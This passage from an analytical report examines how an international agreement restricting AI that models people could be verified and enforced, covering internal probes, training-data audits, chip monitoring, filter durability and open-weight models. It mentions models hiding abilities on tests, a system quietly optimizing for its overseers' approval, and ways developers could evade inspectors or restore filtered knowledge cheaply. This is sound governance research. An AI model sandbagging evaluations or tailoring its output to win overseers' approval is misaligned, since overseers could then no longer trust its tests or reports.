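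Inspectors could catch the training before the launch. If they visited every three months and each visit had a one-in-five chance of exposing it, they would take 15 months on average to find it. By then, all the time the example allows would have passed, and the rivals would not have begun to respond.

Some developers might not join an agreement without good checks. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner".

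### Four claims a developer could make

The developer of a battery-design model might say that it contains no human models. It could mean any of four things:

1. The model shows no knowledge of people in ordinary use.
2. It shows none under strong elicitation, when skilled testers try every prompt and tool they can think of to bring the knowledge out.
3. Nobody can read such knowledge from the model's internal activity.
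4. Nobody can restore such knowledge with a stated budget for further training.

Testers can easily check the claim about ordinary use by sampling chemists' requests and reading the answers. But chemists rarely ask a battery model what their manager will think, so the sample may not include any requests that test the ability to model people.

To show that no prompt can elicit the ability to model people, testers have to search an endless range of prompts, and they may fail to find one that works only because they weren't skilled enough. A model may also score below its actual ability on tests.

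The claim about internal activity is even harder to check, because a model can hold information that rarely or never affects its answers. Testers need access to the weights and need to know what to look for.

The claim about restoration covers every possible training method, including those not yet invented. A new model with random weights contains nothing about people, so it satisfies the claim about internal activity, but a developer with enough data and computing power can still turn it into an assistant. Every model would fail the restoration claim if data and computing power were unlimited, so an agreement would have to set a numerical limit on them. If that limit were very low, the restoration claim could become easier to establish than the one about internal activity, since a model might contain faint traces of information about people that no training within the limit could turn into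 a useful skill.

Which claim matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If members only want to keep each other out of the assistant market, good behaviour in ordinary use may be nearly enough. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a system that quietly optimizes for its judges' approval, which ordinary use could easily fail to reveal. A member that fears sudden defection should care most about whether the ability to model people can be restored, because a rival that can easily convert its models can return to the market quickly.

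### Reading a user's traits from inside a model

Researchers look for information inside a model by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on the numbers the model computes while it processes text. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues probed LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chat model from Meta. They generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social class. After each conversation they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes to predict the trait from the numbers the model computed at that point.

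The probes' best accuracy on conversations left out of their training was 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for social class. Accuracy generally rose in the model's later layers, which suggests the probes weren't just detecting particular words.

Chen and colleagues then altered the model's activity to see whether its answers changed. They asked 30 questions for each trait and had GPT-4 match the altered answers to the traits. GPT-4 matched them correctly at least 93% of the time with the better set of probes. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers shifted its activity toward the pattern for a poorer user, it claimed that there were no direct flights. The model therefore used what it had inferred about the user.

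Real users would probably be harder to read, since a language model playing a teenager is likely to rely on stereotypes. But the result shows that a model can hold information about people that its developer never asked it to learn. A failed probe would be much weaker evidence that a model lacks such information. The probes in this study were linear, so they could only add up weighted numbers and could miss information that the model stored in a more complicated form.

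Wentao Zhu and colleagues (2024) later went beyond demographic traits, using probes to read what characters in a story believed, including false beliefs. When they changed the internal activity that carried this information, the models' accuracy on questions about belief also changed.

All these models had learned from human conversation. A developer of human-blind AI might train on code and scientific papers instead, but both carry information about the people who wrote them. Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues (2015) matched programs from a coding contest to their authors with 94% accuracy among 1,600 programmers. Caliskan and colleagues (2018) later matched compiled programs, which no longer contain comments or layout, to their programmers with 96% accuracy among 100 people. Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used the text and the names in the bibliography to correctly attribute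 up to 73% of scientific papers in collections with as many as 2,000 authors.

Removing the comments from code doesn't stop a model trained on it from learning about people, because the model will predict the next line better if it picks up the programmer's habits. But knowing how someone writes a loop is far from enough to manipulate them. Banning every readable trace of a person would probably ban every model trained on human work, so the members of an agreement would have to specify which information they consider dangerous, such as what an overseer believes or is likely to approve.

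### Disputed tests of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. In the standard test, someone puts an object in a box and leaves, another person moves it, and the subject has to say where the first person will look for it. Michal Kosinski (2024) reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman (2023) had shown that small changes to the story, such as making a container transparent, could make an earlier model answer incorrectly.

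According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers must either accept theory-of-mind tests and conclude that language models have theory of mind, or reject that conclusion and rethink the tests.

An inspector of human-blind AI has to worry about models that can model people but fail the test, whereas most of this dispute concerns models that pass without that ability. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out that a model can pass or fail for reasons the test's designers never intended. For example, a battery-design model would fail every test that uses a story about a moved object because it can't read stories, and the inspector still wouldn't know whether it had learned what its engineers like.

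*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) draws too strong a conclusion from the models' failures. It tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that accuracy fell as the tasks became harder. It concluded that the models lacked the abilities needed for manipulation or scheming, though it acknowledged that larger or later models might pass. But people also do worse on harder questions, so a falling score is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

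In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most of these tests measure the wrong thing for language models. The tests measure whether a model can predict what someone will do, but not whether it adapts its own behaviour to that person. Many open models predicted well but adapted badly, even to partners who followed very simple strategies. Riemer and colleagues add that being good at either skill doesn't imply being good at the other.

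A model that adapts well but can't answer questions about people is a concern for a restriction agreement. If engineers reward designs they like, the model could learn to suit their taste without being able to describe it. Inspectors could test for this by training two copies of a model, each with an overseer who has a different known bias, then giving both copies the same new problems. If each copy's designs fit its own overseer's bias without performing better, the copies would have learned something about their overseers.

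### What a clean result proves

Even a well-designed test can't show that an ability is completely absent. Suppose a model succeeds at a task that requires knowledge of people with probability p. The chance that it never succeeds in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. If inspectors see no successes, the highest value of p they can't rule out with 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

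If a model shows no sign of the ability to model people in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on how often it shows that ability is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A model that answers a million requests a day could therefore still show the ability up to about 1,000 times a day. Inspectors would need about three million tests with no sign of the ability to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The limit holds only for the kind of test they tried. If their questions represented 90% of the model's future uses, they would know nothing about the other 10%, where the model might succeed every time. The limit also assumes that the tests are independent. If they wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the 3,000 results might be little more informative than 30, which would raise the limit to about 10%.

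Multiple-choice tests give much weaker results because a model that knows nothing will get about half of two-option questions right by guessing. If a model got exactly 1,500 out of 3,000 right, inspectors could rule out a true accuracy above roughly 51.5%. A model that knew the answer to 3% of the questions and guessed the rest would reach that accuracy, so the upper limit on how much the model might know is about 30 times as high as in a test where guessing never works.

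A low average rate in testing is also much better evidence about ordinary use than about what someone can elicit by deliberately searching for a weakness. If one prompt in ten million brings out the ability, 3,000 random tests have only a 0.03% chance of including such a prompt. But a user who finds one can reuse it and share it with others.

### Checking how the developer trained the model

Inspectors could instead check the model's training data. If a developer can prove that the model was trained only on chemistry data, inspectors have less reason to suspect that it can model people, even if their tests might have missed that ability.

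*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed that developers give inspectors a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors then have to determine whether that data produced that model. They could do this by repeating the whole run, but that would take about as much computation as the original training.

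The method that needs less computation relies on the fact that, for a while after training on a piece of data, a model fits it unusually well compared with similar data it wasn't trained on. Inspectors can test a 1% sample of the data against saved copies of the model to check whether each stage of training used the data the developer declared. The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single item would scramble the order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same model. The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

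A developer would most likely break a restriction by declaring chemistry data and secretly adding conversations. Inspectors can't test a model's memory of data they don't know about, so they have to repeat some stages of training and compare the results. Choi and colleagues tried this with a small language model. They could detect added data equal to 5% of a single stage, which would be about 25 million tokens (words or parts of words).

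A developer could still hide a modest amount of conversation data in a few stages. Suppose a training run has 100 stages and inspectors pick five at random to retrain. If half the stages contain hidden conversations, the inspectors have a 97% chance of picking at least one of them. The chance falls to 5% if only one stage does, though an unusual jump in the model's weights could draw their attention to it.

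The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the training data isn't known in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and coding, so inspectors would miss an important part of technical models' training. Inspectors would also need to see confidential data and weights, which a developer might refuse to show a foreign government or anyone connected with a rival.

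In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn offer a much stronger guarantee, but one that takes much more effort to provide. Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone could repeat each step exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the same sum can come out slightly differently on two kinds of chip. Gensyn prevented this by fixing the order of every calculation. An auditor can now rerun one step on an ordinary computer and get an identical result, and many auditors working separately can cover the whole run. Even a small amount of undeclared data would change the result of the step where it entered.

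Donaghy and colleagues found that training this way took about five times as long as usual. Partly for that reason, they used roughly a tenth of the data behind a comparable open model and got worse results on standard tests. They also published all their training data, which few commercial developers would do. Even with an exact record of the training data, inspectors would still have to work out what a model had learned from it.

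Cryptography could keep some of this information secret. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider that proving a large language model's whole training process cryptographically would take too much computation to be practical. They instead prove how a finished model scored on an auditor's test, without revealing its weights. Generating the proof for the operations they covered took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. A developer could use such a proof to show that its model was bad at predicting people, but it would only prove that the test had a clean result, with the usual limits of such results.

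### Monitoring chips

A developer could give inspectors accurate records of its chemistry model while hiding an assistant it had trained separately, so inspectors would also need to account for the developer's chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a training transcript matching each fingerprint. Governments would track chips from the factory onward to prevent secret stockpiles.

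The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. It uses Shavit's estimates for chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and assumes the run uses at least twice the permitted computing power.

| Limit on a training run | If one company owns 100,000 chips | If the world has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
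| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

With chips three times as fast, enforcing a worldwide limit of about 10^25 FLOP would mean checking 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A limit at the scale of GPT-3's training run would require more than 7,000. Shavit did not try to cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models, so a developer could easily stay below the limit while converting a general model into an assistant.

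Hidden data centres are a further problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably spot an undisguised site with about 10,000 H100 chips because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if its owner actively hides it.

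A site with 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 11 times the amount used to train GPT-3. That should be enough to train a useful assistant, though probably not one that could compete with the best. Well-known developers may not need a secret site, since they could hide a forbidden run among permitted ones in a data centre they had declared.

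### What inspectors could use now

Much of the monitoring equipment isn't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines six largely independent ways to check large-scale use of AI chips. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get round all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and careful staff.

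A simpler technical option is to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this, but inspectors would still have to compare the recordings with the developer's account.

Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which add hardware testing and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that more access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors would get more useful evidence from walking through a developer's data centres and reading its training code than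 from an unproven chip feature.

Governments could first practise on a narrower problem, checking where exported AI chips are and who uses them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reviews ways to do this. Some, such as video inspections of data centres and audits of sellers' customer checks, are fairly well established. The paper suggests that experience with export controls could help governments monitor later AI agreements.

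*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for enforcing limits on AI research, and several would suit a restriction agreement. One is to station auditors permanently inside developers, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Others include reviewing training data and allowing chips to run only approved models. Restricting chips this way would directly address internal use, but Scher warns that some of his measures aren't ready and others may prove undesirable.

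None of these measures would reliably catch small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that researchers used less than eight H100 chips' worth of computing power to develop about half the algorithmic advances behind two leading models. He considers work on that scale effectively undetectable. A defector could therefore work out how to build a better assistant before starting a training run that inspectors might notice.

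A colleague might notice a violation earlier. Scher recommends secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US securities programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. If a developer had to pay $1 billion for training a secret assistant, the employee who reported it could receive $100 million to $300 million. A reward may need to be that large at a company whose staff hold valuable shares, because exposing the violation could wipe out much of the employee's wealth.

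## Retraining a science model into an assistant

A developer that has kept to a restriction agreement has a science model but no assistant. How quickly it could start selling an assistant depends largely on how it made the science model. It might have taken a general language model and trained it further on science, as Google did with TxGemma. It might have trained a language model only on technical text, after filtering out as much as it could about people. Or it might have a model of proteins, weather or materials that was never trained on natural language.

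The general model is easy to convert into an assistant, but the model without language would have to be replaced almost entirely. Nobody knows how hard it would be to convert the filtered model.

Easy conversion helps loyal members as well as defectors. If rivals had all kept general models, they might respond to a new assistant within weeks, leaving little to gain from defecting first. Rivals with only protein models could need most of a year. Making every member's models hard to convert would therefore reduce the danger from the models themselves, but it would also slow retaliation against a member that had trained an assistant in secret.

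### What further training costs

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Two of them go into predicting the token, and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.

Training it on another 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% as many.

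The table converts these numbers into money and time, assuming that chips run at 34% of their top speed and that an hour on an Nvidia H100 costs $4. Both assumptions come from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

| Training for a 100-billion-parameter model | Operations | Cost | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
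| 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, repeated 15 times | 9 × 10^18 | $30 | Under a minute |
| 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | $200,000 | 2 days |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^23 | $3 million | 1 month |
| 15 trillion tokens, from the beginning | 9 × 10^24 | $30 million | 10 months |

Even the requirements in the last row wouldn't deter a large developer. Anthropic took in $30 million about every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. With 10,000 chips instead of 1,000, the full run would take a month. These costs leave out staff, data and failed experiments, and building one of today's leading assistants would take far more computing power.

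The figure of 100 billion tokens is an assumption. It would be too low if the model had to learn about people almost from nothing, instead of learning to use what it already contained, or if the developer had to mix in a lot of old technical data to keep the model good at science. Maiwald and colleagues saw a mild version of the second problem when restoring one ability made their models slightly worse at others.

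### General models

A developer starting from a general model would probably need far fewer than 100 billion tokens to make a basic assistant. *LIMA* (2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter language model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, written in the style of a helpful assistant, and tested it on 300 new prompts. The model did surprisingly well against ChatGPT, according to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

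*LIMA* proposes that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to answer in. Developers now put much more work into the later stages of training, so fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, as in *LIMA*, would not produce a competitive product in 2026. It might still be enough to turn a chemistry model back into a chatbot.

A general model's ability to reason about people also seems to come from pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) recounts the claim that theory of mind emerged in language models without specific training. Critics objected that the training data contained the test questions and answers. Either way, the models' performance on the tests came from general text, and a general model adapted for chemistry was trained on the same text.

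The developer might not have to retrain anything, because it would probably still have a copy of the general model it started from. If an agreement lets members build science tools on general models, those members could be selling basic assistants again within days.

### Models trained on filtered text

Several groups have tested whether removing a subject from a model's training data keeps that knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

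The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed from the training data. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

That is a large improvement on other safeguards, but 305 million tokens is 0.06% of what the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that it is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues read the experiment as showing that 305 million tokens was about enough to recover the lost ability, and estimated that such a run would cost about $50.

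Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed a much broader subject, medicine, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and it scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, producing a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

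Rathi and Radford thought that putting the medical knowledge back would be quite expensive for an outsider but reasonably efficient for the developer. An outsider may have only the finished model, whereas the developer also has the original data, the training code and the chips. The main threat to a restriction agreement is defection by its own members, so the developer's cost matters more than the outsider's.

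The lost ability can also be cheap to restore in models that don't use language. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens, leaving out viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins than unfiltered ones and about as well on others. Further training on the missing proteins closed the gap within 1.4 billion tokens at every size and cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

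The compute the protein models needed to recover rose from at most 0.44 × 10^18 operations at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 × 10^18 at 3 billion. The larger models also needed a larger share of their original training, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. Either trend could hold at 100 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest model in either study.

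The 1.4 billion tokens are about 0.4% of the protein models' original training. As a rough guide, the same share of 15 trillion tokens would be about 67 billion, and the share in *Deep Ignorance* would be about 8 billion. Both are below the 100 billion in the table, so that assumption looks generous if teaching a model about people takes a similar share of data to teaching it about viruses.

Developers may find ways to make filtered models harder to convert. *DETER* (2026) examines whether a developer can use the excluded text during pretraining, rather than just leaving it out, to make the model resist later training on that subject. It also cites evidence that better-chosen training settings can greatly reduce the durability that earlier studies reported, so a model that resisted one team of testers might not resist a more skilled one. An agreement could require members to harden their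 models this way, but a member that planned to defect could also train an unhardened version.

A developer could also make conversion almost instant. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model so that what it learns about each restricted subject collects in a small separate module. Switching off a module removes most of the model's ability in that subject. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering. They designed the method to give trusted users access to risky knowledge that other users can't reach.

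A member of a restriction agreement could use the same method to sell a science model with its "people" module switched off, then defect by switching it on. Inspectors would have to check that the developer had deleted the module. But it might be hard to confine knowledge of people to one module. The restricted subjects in Roland and colleagues' main test were narrow, such as virology and nuclear physics, and each had only about 0.25% as much text as the core training data.

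### Why knowledge of people may be different

O'Brien and colleagues noted that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggested that filtering suits precise facts that appear in a small subset of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. Filtering should therefore work better for a laboratory technique than for knowledge of people, which appears in nearly everything people write.

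What a model needs to become an assistant is harder to filter out of its training data than medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from stray phrases in them. In their own experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, and their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A classifier can learn fairly well which words are medical, but it would have much more trouble deciding which words in a chemistry paper reveal what the reviewers wanted to hear. A filtered model might therefore keep much of what it needed to become an assistant, and be easier to convert than the medical results suggest.

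Filtering by date is simpler, but it also lets some later information through. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier model that was supposed to contain no information from after 1930 but could name the US president in 1936. They trained their own model, with 7.24 billion parameters, only on English text from 1700 to 1913, and removed modern library stamps and web addresses from the scanned books.

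They then taught two versions to follow instructions, one with 1,000 examples and the other with about 288,000. They built every answer from the words of a historical source, because ordinary examples would have reintroduced modern language. Both versions performed about as well as other historical models that had learned from modern AI systems. A language model trained on filtered text can evidently learn to follow instructions from few examples. But old books say a lot about people, so the experiment doesn't show how well a human-blind model would learn to converse. It also suggests that a restricted developer could accidentally begin converting its model by using examples that an ordinary assistant had written.

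If a filter removed nearly everything about people, conversion could take much more than 100 billion tokens. The filters in the biological studies removed less than a tenth of the data. A filter that also excluded fiction, news, biography and online discussion would probably remove most of the text on the web, and a model trained on the rest would have much more left to learn.

A short course of exercises might not give a science model a theory of mind. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning did not give small models a theory of mind that generalized to new situations. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) also finds that the results depend on model size. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, reasoning quality collapsed during such training, though a model can score well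 on the tests without reasoning as people do. The paper suggests that general pretraining may supply skills that fine-tuning then activates. A thoroughly filtered model would lack that pretraining, so its developer might have to add back a large amount of ordinary text before the exercises helped.

The developer would have no trouble finding text for the retraining. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good data would stop people from restoring dangerous biological knowledge, since the datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about people, by contrast, is plentiful, and a former assistant company might still have years of its users' conversations.

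Researchers could measure how far technical text prepares a model to learn about people. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) did something similar for programming, comparing models trained only on Python code with models that had first learned from ordinary text. It expressed the benefit of the earlier training as the amount of extra Python data that would have helped equally:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

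D_T is that amount, D_F is the Python data used in fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. When Python data was scarce, models trained only on Python stopped improving as they got larger, while models trained first on text kept improving.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) offers a way to estimate the "transfer gap" between any two kinds of data, which indicates whether it is better to collect more data for the new task or do more of the original training. Before signing an agreement, members could use small models to estimate the gap between filtered technical text and conversation. If the gap was wide, they would know that a rival with a model trained on filtered text couldn't quickly return to the assistant market.

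### Models without language

A protein or weather model contains nothing that would help it answer a letter. A developer that wanted to sell its own assistant would have to train a language model from scratch, and the old model would probably contribute almost nothing.

The developer's other assets would matter much more than the old model. A company that gave up assistants to join the agreement would still have its chips, its training software and, at first, engineers who knew how to build a chatbot. It could finish the run in the table's last row within a month if it had 10,000 H100s to spare, though testing and later training would add time. A company that had only forecast the weather might have few of these assets. After several years under an agreement, the former assistant developer would have lost some of them too, as engineers left and their methods went out of date.

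### Joining a science model to an assistant

A developer can also leave its science model unchanged and connect it to a separate assistant, as the developer of the battery-electrolyte tool did. The assistant turns a chemist's request into the input the science model needs and explains the result. The developer doesn't have to train anything, and if it uses an assistant that anyone can download for free, it doesn't have to build one either.

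A language model trained on filtered text can also get missing information from documents. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a chatbot for civil rights archives, explains that fine-tuning changes the model itself, while retrieval changes only the information it receives with a question. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers, the models did well on questions about biology they had never learned. Similarly, a filtered model might read notes about a pupil before setting an exercise. It could repeat that the pupil struggles with fractions but might still be bad at working out why.

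Both arrangements leave the science model's weights unchanged, so an inspector who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong. An agreement would also have to cover what members connect their models to.

Connecting a free assistant would be a quick way to defect but not a very profitable one. Rivals could connect the same assistant just as quickly, so the defector would gain little in the market for tutors or companions. It would gain more from scientists, who would pay for a science model that its rivals didn't have.

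Connecting the science model to an assistant could also bring back the problem that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. Suppose the science model proposes 50 electrolytes and the assistant picks five to show the engineers. If the assistant has learned what the engineers like, it may favour designs that look good to them, even though the model that produced the designs contains no information about people. The engineers could avoid this by testing all 50 in the laboratory, but that would cost ten times as much as testing five.

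## Open-weight assistants that anyone can run

A developer looking for a free assistant to connect to its science model could choose from several good open-weight models. The developer of a closed model controls access, so it can monitor requests, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the UK government, says developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights, because people can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them in private. In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek couldn't have cut them off if they were running their own copies.

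Governments could still make published models harder to use by ordering websites to delete the files and cloud companies to stop running them, though copies on private computers would remain. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Once a model's weights are published, no later agreement can stop people from having an assistant at least that good. In April 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150. If every developer had stopped work when Kimi K2.6 was published, people could have kept using an assistant about as good as GPT-5 indefinitely. Its knowledge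 of current events would have gone out of date, but users could have given it newer documents or trained it further.

### How far open models trail closed ones

| Ability tested | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined (ECI) | The best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
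| Cyber benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | Open models as a group | About 7 months |

For the ECI figure, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model with a lower score still counted as a match if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons when Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

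Even six months may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, which the comparison leaves out.

AISI's short tasks test particular skills, such as finding vulnerabilities or breaking weak cryptography. In its longer tests, a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One of these tests has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

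Later results give less reason to think open models are about to catch up. The last two rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which reported the cyber result in October 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model on cyber when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Moonshot claimed its next model, Kimi K3, was comparable to the best US models, but according to the think tank CFR, a joint US–UK assessment put it about six months behind on cyber.

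None of these tests measures how well a model works out what a person believes or wants, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. A lag of several months probably matters less for a companion chatbot than for a coding agent, because a programmer notices when an agent fails to finish a task, while a lonely user may be content with last year's model.

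### What it takes to run one

Open models have become good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, they thought almost nobody had used DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model released in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

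Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) describes adoption by organisations as widespread. These organisations want to save money, keep their data on their own machines and depend less on a few foreign suppliers. Many send simple or less sensitive work to an open model and keep a closed one for difficult work. Reliable figures on total use are hard to find. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, but download counts don't measure use, since one download might serve many people or none.

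The hardware needed depends on how good an assistant the user wants. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, a common form of compression, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Three standard eight-chip servers would hold them and leave some room for the calculations. At $4 per chip per hour, the servers would cost about $840,000 a year to rent. That is far too much for a household, but if 10,000 people could share them, each would pay about $7 a month.

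People running models at home wait longer for the same quality. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. If that still holds, a person with a good gaming computer can run an assistant roughly as capable as the leading ones of late 2025 without any inspector knowing.

### Two effects on the incentive to defect

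In the five-firm example, free assistants make restraint less valuable, because AI that models people remains available whatever the members do. They also make defection less profitable. Suppose a tutor is worth $30 a month to a family, and an open model gives them $20 of that value after computing costs. A defector can then charge them at most $10 a month, instead of $30.

The table shows how the two effects change the firms' payoffs, separately and together. Each firm still earns 5 from technical work, and rivals are assumed to respond to a defection after one year.

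| Market | Safety value | All hold back | One defects alone | All defect | Discount factor needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 35 | 105 | 25 | 0.875 |
| 50 | 30 | 35 | 55 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 15 | 20 | 105 | 25 | None is enough |
| 50 | 15 | 20 | 55 | 15 | 0.875 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 15 | None is enough |

If free assistants halved the market and changed nothing else, the agreement would be much easier to sustain. If they also halved the safety value, the two effects would cancel out. If the safety value fell to 5 instead, each firm would get 10 if all of them kept the agreement and 15 if all of them broke it, so they would all prefer to sell assistants.

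For any market M and safety value S, the required discount factor is

(M − S)/(0.8M) = 1.25 × (1 − S/M).

Whether the agreement holds depends only on the ratio of the safety value to the market's value. Open models therefore strengthen the agreement if they reduce the market's value by a larger proportion than the safety value, and weaken it if they reduce the safety value by a larger proportion. Once the safety value falls to a fifth of the market's value, the firms gain nothing from the agreement.

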